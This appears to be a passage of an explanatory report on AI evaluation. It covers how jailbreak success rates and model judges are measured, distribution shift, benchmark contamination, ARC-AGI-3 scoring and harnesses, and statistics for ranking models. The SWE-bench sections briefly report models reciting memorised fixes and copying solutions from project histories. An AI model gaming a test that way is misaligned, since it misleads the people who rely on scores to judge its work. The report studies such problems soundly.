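Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. For example, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. These figures do not show which method is better, because their method had 392 tries at each request, from which a program selected the most promising response, while the rival had only one response per request.

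Chu and colleagues gave jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but tried each plain request, with no jailbreak, only once. For one version of Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated them 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges of success, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from the extra tries.

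The choice of requests can also inflate the success rate if answers to harmless requests are counted as successful attacks. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found only one that would clearly have broken the rules if answered. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

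Even when tests use the same requests and the same number of tries, someone has to decide whether the model complied. This is harder than checking an image classifier's answer against a known label, because a response to a harmful request may be evasive, incomplete or useless. Researchers usually use a model as the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such judges with people's verdicts on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task identified 97% of the responses that people judged successful attacks, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were not successes. Three general chat models identified between 6% and 65%. On these responses, the classifier's count of successes would be about 17% higher than people's, and the least sensitive chat model's would be less than a tenth as high.

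A judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. For model A, these conditions and a measured rate of 46% imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%. For model B, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% give a measured rate of 60%.

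Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) both recommend correcting the measured rate for the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Multiplying by precision removes the false successes but does not restore the real successes the judge missed. In the example, it gives 38% for model A and 45% for model B, when both should be 50%. Dividing these figures by the judge's TPR for each model gives the correct 50%. A sound correction therefore needs both of the judge's error rates for each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report them separately.

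Repeated tries make false successes more common. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, but the judge independently mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance. After 100 tries, there is a 63% chance that the judge will have recorded a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports this problem in practice, particularly for a method that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. People checked 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless responses, but its counts require this order.)

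On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. This probably understates how well the judges do in general, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had labelled safe, including most of the obvious refusals. The human ratings also measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

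With a perfect judge, the share of requests that a model withstands would be an upper bound on its robustness under the chosen rules, as it is for images. That guarantee is lost if the judge wrongly counts some attacks as successful, because the model may have withstood more attacks than the score suggests. Published rates often can't be compared, since many papers do not explain how they counted successes or include enough detail to recalculate them. Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their criticism to tests that only look for vulnerabilities. One response that people confirm as harmful is enough to show that a model can produce it, even if nobody knows how often it would.

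## Do scores carry over to new data?

A model's inputs can change even when no one is attacking it, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. A model generalises if it still gives right answers on data it did not learn from. In the basic sense, that means new data from the same source as the training data. Researchers also use the word for data from a different source, which is usually harder for a model.

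### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on fresh data from the same source. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 4,795 photographs to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It labelled 100% of the training photographs and 97.3% of the test photographs correctly, a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

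Training accuracy alone is a poor guide to accuracy on new data, since a program that merely stored every training photograph with its label would score 100%. Accuracy on a held-out test set is a better estimate because the model was not trained on those photographs. With 10,000 test photographs, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point.

The estimate becomes less accurate when developers reuse the test set. If they try hundreds of versions of a model and keep the one with the highest test score, part of its lead may be due to luck on those particular photographs. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on ImageNet in this way for almost a decade.

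### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to find out whether the scores had become inflated (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They repeated the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Crowdworkers saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included photographs from the old test, so the researchers could choose new ones with similar selection frequencies. The new set had 10,000 photographs, ten for each category.

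Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size. Overuse of the old test is also an unlikely cause, because newer models had been through more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. The results fit the line

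new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new photographs were harder.

They tested this by building two more sets from the same candidate photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old test on the main set, but only 3.2 points below on a set limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected. On a set of the most frequently selected photographs, it was 2.1 points above the old test. All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the lowest and highest.

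Even the main set was less closely matched than it seemed. Each photograph received only about ten votes, so a mediocre one could get a high selection frequency by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from the way the new test was built. The ranking of the models is the more lasting result, since it held even on a harder test.

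### Accuracy on the line

The same pattern holds for many larger changes in the data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The points usually fell close to a straight line when both accuracies were put on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the same line.

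Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model with skill s is right about an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test changes μ and σ but not s, so different models' accuracies on the old and new tests lie on a straight line on the probit scale. Suppose σ is 1 for both tests and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A model that gets 80% on the old test will get about 69% on the new one, and a model that gets 90% will get about 82%. The better model stays ahead and loses less accuracy. This assumes that a single kind of skill is enough for every image, which is not always true.

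### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better on shifted data too, a high score on shifted data may reflect nothing more than general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the acc₂ that ordinary models with the same acc₁ tend to have.

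Suppose β is the line for the rebuilt ImageNet test, and model A gets 75% on the old test and 66% on the new one. Ordinary models that get 75% on the old test get about 63% on the new one, so A's effective robustness is about +3 points. Model B gets 80% and 68%. Its expected new score is 68.6%, so its effective robustness is −0.6 points. A does better on the new test than its old score predicts, but B is more accurate on both tests, so most users should prefer B.

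For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data. On a test that scores each model on its worst result among several neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 without this training.

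Across 204 models, most techniques meant to improve robustness had no benefit on natural changes in photographs, and robustness to artificial damage such as blur was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that gave only small gains. One model trained on 11,000 categories of image was 2.1 points above the line, which is the accuracy predicted from a model's score on the original test, while another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. CLIP, a later model that learns from images and their captions, is much further above the line. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, because changing only the size of the training set does not affect effective robustness (a model's distance above the line), according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training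 (CLIP)* (2022).

### When better models do worse

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. One is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. The ordinary test score was therefore almost no help in choosing a model for the new hospital.

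Scores on familiar and new data can even be negatively related. If cows stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the new ones, a model that relies on the background will gain accuracy on the old photographs and lose it on the new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks for one to ten rounds. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The pattern vanished when the researchers pooled the networks and kept only the versions trained for ten rounds, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found negative relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets. Mislabelled training data can also produce a negative relation, as *Accuracy on the wrong line*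 (2024) shows with coloured digits.

An average over all the new data can also hide a subset on which models that do better on familiar data do worse. Suppose model B beats model A on familiar data, and the new data consists of 60 easy images and 40 unusual ones. A gets 36 of the easy images and 28 of the unusual ones right, while B gets 54 and 20. B gets more right overall, 74 to 64, but does worse on the unusual images.

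Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases among chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth, where the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86. A program then searched the fifth collection for images on which better models did worse, and found 55,000 (77% of the collection) with a correlation of −0.60. Because the program was looking for a negative correlation, a small set would be weak evidence, but this set was large. The researchers also checked the result on models not used in the search, and found that randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation. On a set of sketches, the largest clearly negative subset was only 6% of the images, so the problem affects much more of some datasets than others.

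### Worst-group accuracy

When researchers know which kinds of image might cause trouble, they can score each kind separately and report the lowest result:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of acc(g)

Sagawa and colleagues built their bird dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds onto water and landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The model was 97.3% accurate overall but 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% in the worst group.

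Worst-group accuracy is a useful lower limit on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, because that accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. Someone who knows the mixture in the new data can calculate a more realistic figure. Improving worst-group accuracy may also lower overall accuracy. Training the bird model for its worst group and stopping early raised its worst-group accuracy to 86.0% but lowered its average accuracy to 93.2%.

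The limit holds only if the right groups are identified and the makeup of each group stays the same. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group of the bird dataset, the worst-group accuracy of one leading training method fell by about 34.7%.

### Predicting the result without a new test

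Labelled data from a new setting is often expensive, so researchers have looked for properties of a model that predict how well it will generalise. One is sharpness, or how much a small change to the model's internal settings raises its error rate. Earlier work found that some sharpness measures predict the ordinary generalisation gap fairly well.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether generalisation measures still rank models correctly when the images change. They trained many versions of three small networks on CIFAR-10, then compared each measure with the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on damaged images. Measures that worked well on ordinary data did not reliably do so on damaged images. Sharpness still worked comparatively well, while some measures that were weak on ordinary data became more useful.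 Results also depended on how the versions differed. Many measures did little better than chance when the versions had different learning rates, which control the size of each training step.

In a more practical test, Nakai and colleagues used each measure to pick one version from each of 26 sets. They scored each choice by its normalised regret, which is 0 for the version with the smallest drop and 1 for the version with the largest. The best sharpness measure averaged 0.13, compared with 0.39 for a random choice. Picking the version with the highest accuracy on undamaged held-out images scored 0.18, and the margins of error overlap, so sharpness has no proven advantage over that method. A version with a small drop can also still have low accuracy. The study covers only small networks and artificial changes.

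Other methods use the new images but need no labels for them. One learns a confidence threshold on familiar data, then takes the share of new images above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificial damage but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location. For now, testing on a labelled sample from the new setting is a much safer way to estimate accuracy.

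### What counts as new for a language model?

An ImageNet model usually learns from a published set of about 1.3 million photographs, so researchers can tell whether a test photograph is new to it. Language models learn from much of the public web, and most companies don't disclose exactly what they used. Any test question that was online before training may be in the training data, perhaps with its answer. Researchers call this overlap contamination. It can raise a score without any gain in ability, because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out.

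One way to detect contamination is to write new questions that match an old test in style and difficulty, then compare the scores. Some but not all models do markedly worse on new questions that resemble GSM8K. Such a drop doesn't prove contamination, because new questions can be harder by accident, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Comparing several models helps to separate the two causes. If they all lose five points, the new questions are probably harder. If one loses 15 and the others lose five, contamination is a likely reason for the extra ten. A model whose training ended before the old test appeared is a good control, because without one researchers could mistake equal contamination of every model for a harder test.

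Researchers can also try to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that it had released in August 2024. Each task describes a fault in one of 12 public software projects. The model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

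OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. For another task, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included both the name and the later software version that introduced it. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many points this added to their scores.

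The benchmark also had faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a particular function name. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A model scoring near that limit could gain points by remembering the original repairs, even if it was no better at programming.

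### Private test sets

OpenAI called for more tests whose questions experts write privately. Keeping the questions and answers off the web prevents models from learning them by accident. But testing a model means sending it the questions, and the company that runs it could keep them. Developers who receive a score after each attempt can also tune a model to a test they have never seen. The ImageNet results suggest that this kind of tuning may do less harm than people feared, but those models all learned from the same fixed data.

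Keeping a test secret also doesn't fix faulty questions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew the recommendation after another audit, in which its automated review judged 200 of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had also copied the solution from the project's record of past changes.

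These faults affected rankings. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. OpenAI could audit those SWE-Bench Pro tasks because they were public. Outsiders can check a private test for similar faults only if its owner gives them access.

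## Can the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks be scored?

An ImageNet model that labels a new photograph is still doing a familiar task. People can also learn unfamiliar tasks, such as a card game with strange rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way to measure this ability. He argued that skill at one task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by building the right knowledge into a program. A chess program can beat every human player yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, if two people know equally little about a game and reach the same standard, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent.

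Prior knowledge is hard to measure, so Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI, that needs very little of it. The test relies on ideas that almost everyone has, for example that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The third version uses games.

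### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's design. It has 135 small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one public game, the player has to find out how to change a symbol into the right form, then carry it across a map to a matching object. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

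The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games are different enough, the developers ask whether a single program no more than half as long as two separate programs could solve both. They reject levels that a player making random moves would beat more than once in 10,000 tries, but are more lenient with the easy opening levels.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, whose owners must agree not to keep the data, and another 55 for a competition in which no data leaves the foundation's control. It kept most of the games private to limit contamination, and designed the private games to work differently from the public ones.

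About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They saw each game once and received a fee plus $5 for each game they finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, so it describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. A typical person may not be able to solve all of it. According to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

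### Counting actions

The benchmark's metric is called relative human action efficiency. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the model takes a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level that the model does not complete scores 0. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number, l. The score for a game is

game score = min(Σ l over completed levels / Σ l over all levels, Σ (l × S) / Σ l over all levels)

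and the total is the average over all games. The first term in the brackets stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give a maximum of 115%.)

Suppose people need ten actions for level 3 of a five-level game and a model takes 20. The model scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Levels are weighted by their number, so if the model matches the human figure on levels 1, 2 and 4 but never completes level 5, its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4)/15, or 52%. Only actions that affect the game count, so the time a model spends reasoning between moves doesn't lower its score.

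The human figure h was originally the second-best result among about ten first-time players. In April 2026 the foundation replaced it with the median result among players who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle results if an even number completed it. The foundation had found at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know its effect, could rule out the shortest route. On such a level, a lucky player could set a standard that others could not match by reasoning.

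The foundation also raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, because one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent result. If a player is well ahead of the human figure on four levels of the five-level game but scores 25% on level 3, the game score is 85% under the old cap and 97% under the new one. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Scores in 2026

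When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under similar conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The most recent results, from 4 December, are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and manages the model's memory. The Standard harness is the foundation's own minimal version, and the Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer offers to all its customers. The foundation introduced these labels in September, so earlier scores come from the official setup it used at the time.

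| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The foundation runs each test once and does not average over several runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

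### Did the scoring make models look worse?

Critics objected at launch that the foundation's scores for humans and models were not comparable, and The Decoder gave a similar warning. The 100% for humans meant that somebody could solve every game, while the score below 1% for models measured efficiency. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which is a fairer comparison.

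A model can also get a higher efficiency score than one that got further. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports an early competition in which an agent called Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%. Another, Fluxonian, completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, because it used about a ninth as many actions.

The foundation replies that a test of learning has to penalise blind search. The winner of that competition took about 256,000 actions, many of them clicks that did nothing. The foundation squares the ratio because otherwise a model that needs twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which the foundation considers too generous.

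The efficiency penalty cannot explain why the early scores were so low. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level, so under the current rules any completed level is worth at least about (1/5)², or 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% can therefore have completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight, and would have scored at most about 12.5% without the penalty.

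Other critics blamed the input format. People see a coloured picture, but a model receives each screen as text, with a code for the colour of each of 4,096 cells. The foundation responded by testing Claude Opus 4.6 on a variant of one public game. The model scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so the text format did not make the game impossible. It may still have made the game harder, because the harness also let the model run code on its record of the game, which may have helped it to read the screens. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is better evidence for the foundation, because the Provider Adapter manages memory and does not change how the game is shown.

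### How much depends on the harness?

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and found that memory made a large difference (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

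Chollet accepted much of this criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if any customer can use them, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

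Purpose-built harnesses can raise scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran the games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They also had access to the public games while designing the harness. The foundation has evidence that such designs may not carry over to new games. On another public game, which the Duke team had not seen when building its harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

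The choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The foundation defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies alike and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games by keeping its own notes. That is a reasonable basis for comparing models, but the Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, a restriction few people would impose on a human player. The Provider Adapter better indicates what people can expect from a product that keeps its reasoning.

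### Better learning or better preparation?

Better harnesses explain only part of the rise in scores, because scores also rose a great deal when the harness stayed much the same. OpenAI's best result in the official setup went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. With reasoning kept, its models went from 38.3% to 99.9%, although the first figure is for the public games and the second is for the semi-private games.

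GPT-6 Astra's play also suggests real learning within each game. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result is more impressive because the human figure leaves out people who never completed the level. But the foundation paid testers for finishing games, not for saving actions, so they had little reason to think hard before trying something. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but it found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

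Models may also have improved because developers prepared them for this kind of game. Keeping the games private does not rule this out, because anyone can study the format. The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report argues that something similar happened with the earlier grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. In one test, the foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC-AGI. This strongly suggests that the training data included such puzzles, but not that the developer targeted the benchmark. The foundation has offered no comparable evidence for ARC-AGI-3.

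The foundation looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but its documents are inconsistent about which set should be easier. The technical report describes the private games as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. This makes the gap between the two scores difficult to interpret.

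The benchmark's competition allows systems built specifically for it, so the results give some idea of what preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open-weight model on one graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, and saves confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and Faisal gives 72.56% as the winning score in the final results. Both scores are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the Standard harness, though the games were not necessarily the same. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so the agent still had to discover each game's rules, but he designed the whole system around the format.

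Better learning and better preparation probably both contributed. A model cannot work out the rules of a particular game just from being familiar with the format, so one that finishes nearly all the private games must be learning as it plays. But familiarity could make that learning much easier, and the score does not separate the two. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, whereas the metric counts only actions in the game. If a model that has practised on a million similar games and one that has never seen a game both take 20 actions, they get the same score. The metric also leaves out the cost of running the model. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

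The foundation calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that the model has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

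## How are the scores of different models compared and combined?

A lead of a point or two on ARC-AGI-3 may be luck, and the same is true of many published comparisons. For a single test, ordinary statistics can usually settle the question. Ranking models on several tests at once is harder because the order also depends on the rule for combining the scores, and reasonable rules can put different models first.

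### Is a lead larger than chance?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to measure this uncertainty. For a score s on n independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score and will contain the true average for about 95% of samples.

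Suppose model A answers 166 of 200 questions correctly (83%) and model B answers 160 (80%). Their standard errors are 2.7 and 2.8 percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.7² + 2.8²), or 3.9 points, which is more than A's 3-point lead.

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard batch lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. A paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question, is therefore more precise than a comparison that treats the two scores as independent.

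| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 16 |
| A wrong | 10 | 24 |

The models score differently on only 26 questions. The difference is +1 on 16 of them, −1 on 10 and 0 on all the other questions. The average difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the confidence interval for A's lead runs from −2 to +8 points. Pairing has made the interval about a third narrower, but the test still doesn't show which model is better.

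A bigger test would help. To detect a true gap of δ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

questions, where ω² is the variance of the question-by-question differences. In the example ω² is 0.13, so detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,100 questions. Asking each question several times also helps if a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

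Related questions add less information than independent ones. The 2,500 questions in the mathematics benchmark MGSM are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for real models rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

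Published comparisons often skip these steps. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Showing one error bar beside each model on a leaderboard only partly solves the problem, because the margin for a paired comparison depends on both models (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). These error bars also don't cover the effect of rewording, which can change the order of the models by itself.

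### Averages and win rates

The simplest way to combine test scores is a weighted average, as in the HALF fairness score. Even with equal weights, a test affects the ranking more if its scores are more spread out. If models score between 88% and 92% on one test and between 30% and 70% on another, the second test will largely decide the order.

Mean win rate avoids this problem by ignoring the size of each gap. It measures how often a model beats another model, averaged over all tests and all other models. Stanford researchers used it to rank models in HELM, a large collection of tests introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

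A weakness of ranking models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins, is that the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests, so A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. The benchmark's developers then add model C, which scores below both on the three tests A won and between them on the other two. B now wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six, so B leads by 0.7 to 0.6.

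| Tests | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

Each model now has ten comparisons. A beats B three times and C three times, for a score of 0.6. B beats A twice and C five times, for a score of 0.7. B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed and C never came first on any test.

The actual scores would show directly how far B beat A on tests 4 and 5. C's position between them on those tests is only weak evidence that B's wins were large, and so a weak reason to accept the new order, because whether a model falls between two others depends on which models people happen to submit.

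Such reversals happen in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and answer length, a method that always gives the same order as mean win rate. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, partly because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

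### Why no voting rule is perfect

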